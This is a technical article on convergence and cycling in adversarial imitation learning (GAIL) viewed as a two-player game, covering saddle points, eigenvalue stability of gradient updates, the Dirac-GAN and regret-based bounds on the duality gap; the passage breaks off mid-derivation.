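# Convergence and Cycling in Adversarial Reward Learning Viewed as a Two-Player Game

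## The game between a reward-learning classifier and a policy

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent to behave like an expert, with only recorded demonstrations as a guide and no hand-written reward. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Reinforcement learning uses the discriminator's output as the reward for improving the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the best-known version in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL).

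The classifier and the policy form a two-player game because each one's update changes the problem the other faces. Unlike ordinary training, the game has no single loss to minimise. The pair may converge, with the policy matching the expert, or circle that point without settling. Training may also collapse, so that the reward no longer provides a useful training signal or the policy settles on behaviour that scores well without resembling the expert's. Much of the theory about which outcome to expect comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator of images or other data against a discriminator. Some of that theory applies less well when the generator is a policy acting over many steps.

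### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state-action pair, and transition probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards along an episode, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

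Santana (2025) gives a two-state example in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. State A is hard ground and state B is sand with food on it. In A, the action "move" leads to B with probability 0.8, while "stay" slips into B with probability 0.1. In B, "stay" always works and earns a reward of 1. Every other choice in either state earns 0. If γ is 0.9 and the agent starts in A, an agent that moves in A and stays in B has an expected return of 8.78. An agent that always stays has an expected return of 4.74, which it earns only because it sometimes slips into B. Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the policy's expected future reward from each state. For the moving agent, a correct critic would output 8.78 at A and 10 at B.

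The occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a) records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t. For the moving agent, it is 1.22 on (A, move) and 8.78 on (B, stay), which sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Some authors multiply by 1 − γ so that the total is 1. The expected return is Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in the occupancy measure for any reward function.

A table of numbers is a valid occupancy measure only if the weight on each state equals its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs. These constraints are linear, so, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the valid measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Ho and Ermon rely on an older theorem by Syed and colleagues that each valid measure belongs to exactly one policy.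 Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total weight on state s gives that policy's probability of taking action a in s.

Averaging two occupancy measures therefore gives another valid one, but its policy is not generally the average of the two policies' action probabilities. The average of the moving agent's and the staying agent's occupancy measures belongs to a policy that moves from A with probability 0.19 and earns 6.76, the midpoint of the two returns. Averaging their action probabilities instead gives an agent that tosses a coin at every visit to A and earns 8.02. The 0.19 policy has the same occupancy measure as an agent that tosses a coin once, at the start of the episode, and then follows one of the two policies to the end. Choosing a policy this way is called a mixture policy, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) restates the theorem that any mixture policy can be converted into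 a single policy with the same value. Because the two kinds of averaging differ, a problem that is convex in occupancy measures need not be convex in the parameters of a policy network.

### The GAIL objective and training loop

GAIL looks for a policy π and a discriminator D that solve

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Here D(s,a) is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert, and the two expectations are discounted sums over the expert's and the learner's episodes. Ho and Ermon defined D as the probability that the pair came from the learner. All the formulas below use the opposite convention, as do most current implementations, according to Santana. The last term, weighted by λ ≥ 0, rewards randomness. H(π) is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s), which grows as the policy spreads its choices across more actions.

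The objective also contains a penalty on the reward, which this form hides. Ho and Ermon start from a more general problem, in which the reward r is chosen to maximise the expert's return minus the learner's, less a convex penalty ψ(r), while the policy responds. With a constant ψ, the solution matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. This is a poor goal in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations omits most state-action pairs and the learner would have to avoid every omitted pair. If ψ instead allows only rewards that are weighted sums of a few hand-picked features, the problem scales well, but the learner can solve it without imitating the expert.

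GAIL's penalty lies between those extremes. It requires positive rewards and equals the average of r − log(1 − e^(−r)) over the expert's data. Substituting r = −log(1 − D) turns this term into r − log D. The r cancels against the expert's return, leaving E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)], the objective of an ordinary classifier. For a single pair, the term is smallest at r = log 2, where D = 1/2 and the discriminator considers expert and policy equally likely. The penalty therefore pulls the reward on expert data towards log 2.

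Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits. Ho and Ermon collected 5,000 pairs per round on small control tasks and 50,000 on simulated robots.
2. Update the discriminator by gradient steps that raise D on expert pairs and lower it on the new learner pairs.
3. Give each recorded pair the learned reward r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is high where D is near 1.
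4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step, with a critic to reduce noise.

These updates alternate, so the policy step uses the discriminator that has just changed. Some of the theory instead assumes simultaneous updates, in which both players step from the same old values. In the original experiments, a run lasted between 200 and 1,500 rounds, and λ was zero on every task except Reacher, a simulated arm. On the other simulated robots, the learned policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. They matched the expert on Humanoid, the hardest of these, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never passed 60%.

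Later work keeps the loop but changes individual steps. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) separates discriminator training from the formula that converts D into reward. The choice of formula matters because some formulas saturate. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the loop to the reasoning traces of language models. To stabilise training, it runs several discriminator steps per policy update, stores traces from earlier rounds, and caps the size of the reward.

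GAIL closely resembles a GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed a generator that turns random noise into samples and a discriminator that separates them from real data. In GAIL, the policy replaces the generator and expert state-action pairs replace the real data. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proves that one reward-learning algorithm is equivalent to a GAN whose generator has a known density. A GAN's generator receives the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the sample, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel of an image. But in GAIL the environment produces the states, and *Dyna-AIL* (Saxena, Sivanandan and Mathur, 2019) points out that the gradient with respect to the state does not pass back through the environment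 to the policy. The policy gets only a number for each state-action pair and has to find out by trial which actions raise the total. Its actions also determine which states it visits next, so changing one action shifts the data at every later step.

### Where the game has a saddle point

Leave out the penalties for a moment and let the payoff be the expert's return minus the learner's under the learned reward:

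f(ρ, r) = Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a)) r(s,a)

The reward player maximises f and the policy player minimises it. f is linear in each of r and ρ when the other is fixed. The occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set. If the set of allowed rewards is also closed, bounded and convex (for example, all rewards between −1 and 1), the minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. A saddle point still exists with a convex penalty on the reward or an entropy bonus for the policy, because f stays concave in r and convex in ρ. Under similar conditions, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show in *Of Moments and Matching* that the value of the game is zero whenever the policy class contains the expert's policy.

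At a saddle point of f the learner earns exactly the expert's return under every reward in the class, and the learned reward is one for which the expert's policy is optimal. A constant reward always qualifies. GAIL with λ = 0 selects precisely that one. Against a fixed policy, the best discriminator follows the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, with occupancy measures in place of data densities:

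D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

Once the two occupancy measures agree, D equals 1/2 on every pair the expert visits, and the learned reward there is log 2, about 0.69. A constant reward is an odd incentive. If all episodes have the same length, every policy that keeps to those pairs earns the same return, so the policy gains nothing by leaving the expert's behaviour and loses nothing either. Only the discriminator's later reaction to a departure creates a reason to come back. (An entropy bonus breaks the tie, and in doing so moves the resting point.)

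The existence of a saddle point does not guarantee that training reaches it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that GANs converge if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and the generator's distribution is updated directly in small steps. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs states that such results depend on convexity and do not apply to neural networks, which are updated in parameter space. The same limitation applies to GAIL.

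### Two readings: matching the expert and explaining the expert

The order of the two optimisations suggests two accounts of what adversarial imitation does.

In the min-max reading, the policy is the outer player, and the reward player fully optimises the reward against each policy. The policy then minimises a distance between its own occupancy measure and the expert's. With GAIL's objective, this distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. With rewards between −1 and 1 and no other penalty, it is the sum of |ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)| over all state-action pairs. An algorithm based on this reading takes many discriminator steps for each policy step. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) analyses a nested loop of this kind.

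In the max-min reading, the reward player is in the outer loop. The policy player computes a best response to each candidate reward, and the reward player looks for the reward under which the expert compares best with that response. This is inverse reinforcement learning, the older project of inferring what an expert is trying to achieve. Ho and Ermon show that it is the convex dual of occupancy matching, with the learned rewards acting as Lagrange multipliers that penalise deviations from the expert's occupancy measure. The approach is computationally demanding because every change of reward requires solving a new reinforcement-learning problem. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as perhaps the most common strategy for solving the game, and adds that any adversarial method, whichever player is in the outer loop, has to solve a potentially hard exploration problem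 at least once.

The names can mislead because they depend on the sign of the payoff. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "Min-Max-IRL" for the problem in which the reward is the outer variable, since the reward player minimises in its formulas.

When a saddle point exists, the two orders give the same value, so the game should end in the same place under either reading. The readings differ in what an algorithm returns. Solving the max-min problem yields a reward, and one must then run reinforcement learning on it to obtain a policy. Ho and Ermon prove that this recovers the right policy, but their proof uses the entropy term, which makes the best response unique. Without that term, the final reward may be constant and fail to distinguish between policies. In practice, GAIL follows neither reading strictly, because each player takes a small step instead of completing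 its response. This saves a great deal of computation but also allows the players to cycle.

### The one-state game

A much smaller game keeps this difficulty and removes everything else. There is one state, an episode lasts one step, and there are two actions. The expert takes action 1 with probability q and the learner takes it with probability p. Action 1 earns the learned reward w, between −1 and 1, and action 2 earns nothing. The expert's return is wq and the learner's is wp, so the reward player maximises

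w(q − p)

and the policy player minimises it. With only one state, the occupancy measure is just (p, 1 − p), and averaging policies is the same as averaging occupancy measures.

Suppose q = 0.7. The only saddle point is p = 0.7, w = 0, where the learner copies the expert's frequencies and the reward is flat. The duality gap measures the distance from this point. It is the total that the two players could gain by best responses to each other's current strategies, and it is zero at the saddle point and positive everywhere else. At p = 0.4 and w = 0.5, the payoff is 0.15. The reward player could raise it to 0.3 by setting w = 1, and the policy player could lower it to −0.15 by always taking action 1, so the gap is 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45.

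Suppose both players take small gradient steps, starting from p = 0.4 and w = 0. The learner takes action 1 too rarely, so w rises, and a positive w pushes p up. When p reaches the correct value, 0.7, w is at its peak and still pushing p up, so the policy overshoots. An eigenvalue calculation shows that the long-run motion depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether the updates are simultaneous or alternating.

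The one-state game lacks a source of damping that GAIL may have, which matters for that calculation. This is because GAIL's logarithmic loss is curved in the discriminator's output, whereas w(q − p) is linear in each variable.

### What the outcomes look like during training

Researchers usually track the discriminator's loss or accuracy and the policy's return under the task's true reward. Benchmarks supply this reward for evaluation, but real applications often lack it. When training converges, the return rises to the expert's level and stays there. With equal numbers of expert and learner pairs, the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50% and its average loss settles near log 2, or about 0.693.

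Cycling makes the policy's return oscillate. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) trained a widely used GAIL variant on simulated robots with four expert demonstrations. On Walker 2D, a two-legged walker, the return oscillated throughout training. On Reacher, it continued to spike after it had matched the expert's. These curves are averages over five runs, which tends to flatten swings that are out of step, so single runs may well have been rougher. Noisy gradient estimates and a policy that sometimes falls over also produce jagged curves, so a jagged return does not establish that the players are circling a saddle point. A regular lag between the discriminator's movements and the policy's, like that between w and p in the one-state game, would be stronger evidence.

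Collapse is harder to recognise, since the discriminator's loss and accuracy can look the same as when training succeeds. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%, close to the values expected at the saddle point, but the policy had become passive and drifted to the centre of the board. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output D fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned a real feature of expert play. However, D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, so the reward under GAIL's formula would vary only between about 0.69 and 0.74.

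They avoid blaming the failure on this narrow range, because the setup had another flaw. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the learner's could reach 1.0 and were exactly at that limit on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator that made full use of action size should have separated the two almost perfectly. Its accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that it was weak or restrained, and the training procedure did freeze it whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples passed 75%. A loss near log 2 can mean either that the policy has matched the expert or that the discriminator has missed obvious differences.

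## Why gradient updates cycle instead of converging

In the one-state game, the policy overshoots because the learned reward is still positive when p reaches the expert's frequency. The policy can still converge if its swings shrink on every pass. Near a saddle point, the eigenvalues of the joint update determine whether they shrink.

### The eigenvalue test

The vector z contains the parameters of both the policy and the discriminator. With very small steps, training follows the differential equation dz/dt = F(z), where F contains both players' gradient steps. F is zero at a saddle point. A small displacement d from that point changes at the rate Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at the saddle point.

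An eigenvalue a + bi of J scales one component of the displacement by e^(at) over time t and rotates it by b radians per unit of time. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the displacement shrinks exponentially, and training converges from any start close enough to the saddle point. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, training moves away from the saddle point from almost every nearby start. If the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, the linear approximation predicts rotation, and the nonlinear terms it omits determine whether the pair drifts inward, drifts outward or keeps circling.

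In ordinary training, all parameters descend a single loss, so J is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, and the parameters cannot rotate in this way. In a zero-sum game, the discriminator's effect on the policy's step and the policy's effect on the discriminator's step have opposite signs. This part of J is therefore antisymmetric, and on its own it has purely imaginary eigenvalues. Any damping has to come from the rest of J, which describes how each player's step depends on that player's own parameters.

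Real training takes steps of some finite size h. With simultaneous updates, each component of the displacement grows or shrinks by the factor |1 + hλ|, where λ is its eigenvalue. For λ = −a ± bi, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, derive the condition for shrinking:

h < 2a/(a² + b²)

Weak damping therefore requires small steps. With damping a = 0.001 and b = 0.5, the updates converge only if the step size h is below 0.008. With a = 0, they don't converge at any step size.

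### The one-state game has no damping

In the one-state game the payoff is w(q − p), so the two gradient steps are

dp/dt = w and dw/dt = q − p

The Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so its eigenvalues solve λ² + 1 = 0 and are ±i. Because the equations are linear, there are no higher-order terms to make the orbits spiral inward or outward. The squared distance from the saddle point, (p − q)² + w², has time derivative 2(p − q)w + 2w(q − p) = 0, so each orbit is a circle.

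If q = 0.7 and the players start at p = 0.4 and w = 0, the circle has radius 0.3. The learner's frequency p swings from 0.4 to 1 and back every 2π (about 6.3) units of time, and w oscillates a quarter of a cycle out of step with it. The duality gap varies between 0.09 and 0.37 and never reaches zero.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Now let both players take simultaneous steps of size h. The new squared distance is

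(p − q + hw)² + (w − h(p − q))² = (1 + h²)((p − q)² + w²)

so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1 this is only half a percent, but it compounds to a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the growth with a picture: the continuous path follows a circle, while a finite step goes along the tangent and lands outside it.

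Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not reverse it. At h = 0.1, one turn takes 63 steps and increases the distance from the saddle point by 37%. At h = 0.05, the increase is 17% per turn. A run at h = 0.1 that starts at p = 0.69, 0.01 from the saddle point, reaches the limit p = 1 after roughly 720 steps. If the algorithm then clips p at 1, the spiral stops growing, but instead of converging, the pair settles into a loop in which p swings between about 0.35 and 1.

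Alternating updates behave differently. Suppose the reward player steps first, as in GAIL, and the policy responds to the new reward:

w' = w + h(q − p), then p' = p + hw'

Substitution shows that these steps leave one quantity unchanged:

(p − q)² + w² − h(p − q)w

For h below 2, this quantity is constant along an ellipse around the saddle point. At h = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, with its longest radius about 5% greater than its shortest. Bailey and colleagues prove the general version for any unconstrained game whose payoff is linear in each player's strategy. They note that alternating updates amount to a symplectic integrator, a numerical method physicists use for planetary orbits because it approximately preserves energy. Larger games have a similar limit on step size. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*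 (2021), alternating updates stay bounded for steps up to 2 divided by the largest singular value of the payoff matrix, whereas simultaneous updates diverge at every step size.

Alternating the updates therefore stops the strategies from spiraling outward, but they still rotate. It also improves the average of the strategies along the path, and *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) extends this advantage to games with constrained strategies.

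The bounded ellipse assumes exact gradients, but GAIL estimates them from sampled behaviour. If the reward player estimates p from 1,000 samples, the standard error near p = 0.7 is about 0.014. Each alternating step adds a small random error to w, and nothing damps these errors. With h = 0.1, a run that begins exactly at the saddle point would typically be about 0.05 away after 1,000 steps, and that distance would keep growing with the square root of the number of steps. Alternating training without damping can therefore still drift outward, though much more slowly than simultaneous training.

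### Random and deterministic experts

Policy networks rarely store a probability directly. With two actions, they usually output a number θ and convert it to p = σ(θ), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) is the sigmoid function. Suppose the policy's update is dθ/dt = w while the reward player still follows dw/dt = q − p. Then the conserved quantity is

G = w²/2 + log(1 + e^θ) − qθ

The first term changes at the rate w(q − p), the second at pw and the third at −qw, so the three rates sum to zero. The second and third terms add up to −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), the cross-entropy between the expert's action frequencies and the learner's.

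When q lies strictly between 0 and 1, the cross-entropy has its minimum at p = q and rises without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so all orbits are closed. If q = 0.7 and training starts at p = 0.4 and w = 0, the learner's frequency swings between 0.4 and about 0.91. The eigenvalues at the saddle point are ±i√(q(1 − q)), so small loops slow down as the expert becomes more predictable, taking 13.7 units of time at q = 0.7 and 63 at q = 0.99.

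At q = 1 the cycle disappears. The conserved quantity becomes w²/2 − log p, and dw/dt = 1 − p is positive as long as the learner sometimes takes action 2. The learned reward can only rise, so p eventually rises too and tends to 1. From p = 0.7 and w = 0, w settles at √(−2 log 0.7), about 0.84. This limit is a saddle point because at p = 1 the reward player earns zero whatever w is, and any positive w makes action 1 the learner's best choice. The final reward still favours the expert's action, unlike the flat reward at the saddle point for a random expert. The eigenvalue test would miss this outcome because p = 1 corresponds to an infinite θ, so there is no finite point at which to compute a Jacobian.

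The update dθ/dt = w is the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the action probabilities. The ordinary gradient with respect to θ has an extra factor of p(1 − p). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax policy, natural-gradient steps are the same as multiplicative-weights updates, which multiply each action's probability by the exponential of its payoff and then renormalise. Trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm Ho and Ermon used, also moves in the natural-gradient direction.

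The ordinary gradient gives the same two outcomes at different speeds. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which each player's parameters pass through a smooth function before entering a payoff like w(q − p). It proves that with two strategies per player and an interior saddle point, the orbits are periodic whenever the functions allow the players to reach that point. For sigmoid functions, finite simultaneous steps never bring the players closer to the saddle point, as measured by the conserved quantity. If the functions have local optima, training can also stop at points that are not equilibria of the underlying game.

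At q = 1, the ordinary gradient still takes p to 1, but the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. Once w has reached its upper limit of 1, the gap 1 − p falls only as 1/t under the ordinary gradient, but exponentially under the natural gradient. The same factor slows a nearly deterministic policy's response to changes in the reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) removes this factor by skipping the gradient through the softmax, and reports better results than ordinary policy gradients in two simplified poker games and Goofspiel, a bidding card game.

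### The Dirac-GAN

A deterministic target does not always stop the cycling. Mescheder and colleagues demonstrate this with the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with one parameter per player. All the real data sit at the point 0, and the generator puts all its samples at a single point u. The discriminator has a slope v and estimates the probability that a point x is real as D(x) = σ(vx). (The original gives D the opposite sign.) Apart from a constant, the payoff is log(1 − σ(uv)), which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises. The gradient steps are

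du/dt = σ(uv)v and dv/dt = −σ(uv)u

The common factor σ(uv) changes the speed of the motion but not its path, which is the same circle as in the one-state game. Four lemmas describe the behaviour:

- The only equilibrium is u = v = 0, where the eigenvalues are ±i/2 (Lemma 2.2).
- In continuous time u² + v² stays constant, so no path converges unless it starts at the equilibrium (Lemma 2.3).
- Simultaneous steps increase the distance from the equilibrium at every step size and from every other start. Near it, the growth factor is √(1 + h²/4) per step (Lemma 2.4).
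- Alternating steps have eigenvalues of absolute value 1 as long as h√(n_g n_d)/2 is at most 2, where n_g and n_d are the numbers of generator and discriminator steps per round (Lemma 2.5).

The last lemma does not rule out very slow convergence to the equilibrium, but in simulations the alternating updates kept circling with no sign of converging. Extra discriminator steps speed up the rotation without damping it.

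The generator overshoots as the learner does in the one-state game, because the discriminator's slope v is steepest when the generator reaches the data. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data moves off if v is not zero. When the generator is on the data, D equals 1/2 on every real and generated point for any v, so the classification loss does not push v toward zero.

Fully training the discriminator does not solve the cycling problem. Unless u is 0, no slope is best, because a steeper one always separates the two points better.

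Changing the generator's objective helps a little. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator should maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D), because the latter gives almost no gradient when D is near 0. Some imitation methods similarly use log D as the learned reward. On the Dirac-GAN the eigenvalues remain ±i/2, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that the curvature now pulls the continuous path inward, with the distance falling in proportion to 1/√t. Their approximate solution, √(8/t), implies that going from a distance of 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 190 turns. With h = 0.1, the outward push of simultaneous steps roughly balances this weak pull at a distance of 0.45, so training would hover there instead of converging.

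### When the discriminator's loss supplies damping

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, reach the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. Their Theorem 3.1 states that a GAN with the usual logarithmic loss converges exponentially from any start near a suitable equilibrium. It requires four conditions:

1. At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data distribution and D equals 1/2 on all the data.
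2. The loss is curved at that point. The logarithmic loss qualifies.
3. A small change of parameters in any direction either has no effect at all or has one that shows up in second derivatives. For the discriminator, the effect is a change in its output on the data. For the generator, it is a change that the discriminator can pick up.
4. Every generator near the equilibrium has the same support as the data, meaning that it produces samples in exactly the same region.

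Under these conditions, with the logarithmic loss, the discriminator's rows of the Jacobian are (−K/2, C/2) and the generator's rows are (−Cᵀ/2, 0). C measures how a change in the generator alters the discriminator's gradient, and it produces the rotation. K supplies the damping and is the average, over the data, of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the discriminator's raw score (its output before the sigmoid) with respect to its parameters. The generator has no damping of its own, because every generator does equally well against a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere. But the rotation keeps turning the generator's error into discriminator error, which K can reduce.

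The same formula explains the Dirac-GAN. Its raw score is vx, so the gradient with respect to v is x, which is zero at the only data point. K is therefore zero, so there is no damping.

In the one-state game, GAIL's logarithmic loss can stop the cycle that appears with the linear payoff w(q − p), provided both players use all the actions. When GAIL's discriminator, with a separate raw score for each action, replaces w and the policy adjusts p directly, K has the expert's frequencies, 0.7 and 0.3, on its diagonal. The three eigenvalues are about −0.26 and −0.12 ± 0.69i. The players still circle the equilibrium, but the swings shrink by about two-thirds on each turn, and simultaneous steps converge if h is below about 0.5.

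Shared support does not help when the loss is linear. The Wasserstein GAN uses the discriminator's raw score in the payoff, so the second condition fails. In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, the data are uniform between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies uniform noise by a number, and the discriminator's score is a multiple of x². The eigenvalues are −0.05 ± 0.33i with the logarithmic loss and ±0.67i with the linear one. In their plots, the ordinary GAN converged while the Wasserstein GAN cycled.

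In this example, the generator's range changes slightly whenever its multiplier does, so the fourth condition does not strictly hold. Convergence also provably holds under a weaker condition. The equilibrium discriminator must output 1/2 on both the data and the samples of nearby generators, and any nearby discriminator that outputs 1/2 on the data must also output 1/2 on those samples. Shared support is thus sufficient but not necessary. The Dirac-GAN fails both versions of the condition, because a generator beside the data point has a different support, and a discriminator with a small slope can output 1/2 at the data point but not at the generator's point.

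Both results are local, and neither gives the size of the region from which training converges. Damping can also be too weak to help in practice. Mescheder and colleagues point out that if the data fill the space but lie close to a thin surface, the eigenvalues are very near the imaginary axis. Convergence is then guaranteed in theory but may require impractically small steps.

### What this implies for a deterministic robot task

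In a robot task where the expert always applies the same motor command in a given state, the expert's state-action pairs lie on a thin surface within the high-dimensional space of possible pairs. A typical learner draws its commands from a Gaussian distribution, so its pairs cover the whole space around that surface. The expert's and learner's distributions therefore have different supports, which makes the task closer to the Dirac-GAN than to the setting of Nagarajan and Kolter's main theorem.

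A deterministic expert made training converge in the q = 1 game because the policy could not overshoot. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the learner could approach the expert's behaviour from only one side. A motor command, however, can usually be too large or too small, so the learned reward can move the policy past the expert's value in either direction. If the expert always pushes a motor to its limit, the task is again more like the q = 1 game.

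The learner's randomness adds some damping. Suppose the expert's command is 0, the learner's commands have mean u and standard deviation s, and the discriminator has the linear score of the Dirac-GAN. The learner's samples spread over nonzero values of x, where the discriminator's slope affects the score, and the eigenvalues gain a real part of −s²/8. With s = 0.1, the swings take about 44 turns around the equilibrium to halve, and simultaneous steps must be smaller than 0.01 to converge. The damping fades as the policy improves, because a discriminator that could detect the spread would push s towards the expert's value of zero.

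*AMP* (2021), which trains simulated characters to move in the style of recorded motion clips, similarly attributes instability partly to discriminators with a non-zero slope on the real data. This slope can make the policy overshoot the data and oscillate. The method therefore penalises the slope, and in its experiments the penalty was crucial for stable training.

### Recurrence in larger zero-sum games

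The two-action results carry over to a broad class of games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses players who follow the regularised leader. Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, then plays the mixture of actions that maximises its expected total minus a convex penalty. With an entropy penalty, the mixture is a softmax of the totals. With a quadratic penalty, it is a projection of the totals onto the set of valid probabilities. The two players may use different penalties.

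Some zero-sum games have an interior equilibrium, which gives every action of both players a positive probability. In continuous time, almost every learning path in these games returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence. It is weaker than a closed orbit, since with many actions a path may wander for a long time before coming back.

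The proof combines two facts. First, a player's payoff for each action depends only on what the opponent does, so the flow preserves volume in the space of payoff differences, and a cloud of starting points can never contract to a single point. Second, a conserved quantity keeps each path within a bounded region. For one softmax player and one quadratic player, this quantity has the form of G in the one-state game. Poincaré proved in 1890 that a volume-preserving flow in a bounded region is recurrent.

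Without an interior equilibrium, the cross-entropy decreases until the players use only actions that appear in some equilibrium. From then on, they move only among those actions. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) illustrates both cases with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Play circles along level sets of the cross-entropy in the standard version, which has an interior equilibrium, and moves to the boundary in a version without one.

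Imitation learning fits this framework if the environment is finite and the learned reward for each state-action pair can take any value between −1 and 1. The policy player then mixes over deterministic policies, and the reward player mixes over reward tables whose entries are all −1 or 1. If the expert takes every action with positive probability in every state, the game has an interior equilibrium, so regularised learners keep cycling. If the expert is deterministic, only policies that match it in every state it visits survive, so the learner's occupancy measure converges to the expert's, as p did in the q = 1 game. This conclusion assumes continuous time and exact payoffs, and it applies to mixtures over whole policies rather than the weights of a neural network.

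When both players use multiplicative weights with simultaneous, finite steps, play does not stay near an interior equilibrium. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that play drifts to the boundary and fluctuates erratically there. It extends the finding that play leaves the equilibrium's neighbourhood to almost all zero-sum games. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves a similar result for players who update from sampled actions. Once their strategies leave a given region in the interior, the expected time to return is infinite. A policy trained this way would look nearly deterministic at almost any moment, even if the expert split its choices 70 to 30 between two actions.

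## Convergence of the average policy and of the final policy

In the one-state game, the learner can circle the expert's frequency forever while its average over time converges to that frequency. The same holds in any two-player game whose payoff is linear in each player's strategy, provided both players have low regret. Many convergence proofs for adversarial imitation use this fact, so they apply to an average of all the policies from training. Proofs that the last iterate (the final policy) converges need some form of damping.

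### From low regret to a small duality gap

Suppose the game runs for K rounds. In round k the policy has occupancy measure ρ_k, the learned reward is r_k, and the payoff f(ρ_k, r_k) is the expert's return minus the learner's. A player's regret is the amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the strategies that the player actually used:

R_reward = max over r: Σ f(ρ_k, r) − Σ f(ρ_k, r_k)

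R_policy = Σ f(ρ_k, r_k) − min over ρ: Σ f(ρ, r_k)

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than K whatever the opponent does, so that the regret per round tends to zero. The argument from regret to the duality gap takes three steps:

1. Add the two regrets. The actual payoffs cancel, which leaves max over r of Σ f(ρ_k, r) minus min over ρ of Σ f(ρ, r_k).
2. Divide by K. Because f is linear in each argument, the average of f(ρ_k, r) over the rounds equals f(ρ̄, r), where ρ̄ is the average occupancy measure. Likewise, the average of f(ρ, r_k) equals f(ρ, r̄).
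3. The result is max over r of f(ρ̄, r) minus min over ρ of f(ρ, r̄), which is the duality gap of the averaged pair. It equals (R_reward + R_policy)/K.

In imitation, the policy player could always have copied the expert, which makes the payoff zero under every reward. The minimum in step 3 is therefore at most zero, and

max over r: f(ρ̄, r) ≤ (R_reward + R_policy)/K

No reward in the class separates the average policy from the expert by more than the regret per round. If the payoff is nonlinear but still convex in ρ and concave in r, the duality gap is at most the regret per round rather than equal to it. The argument does not require the current pair (ρ, r) to converge.

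Ordinary gradient steps have low regret if they are small enough. In the one-state game, let the policy player move p by hw and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. For any fixed alternative p*, expanding the square gives

w_k(p* − p_k) ≤ [(p_k − p*)² − (p_{k+1} − p*)²]/(2h) + h w_k²/2

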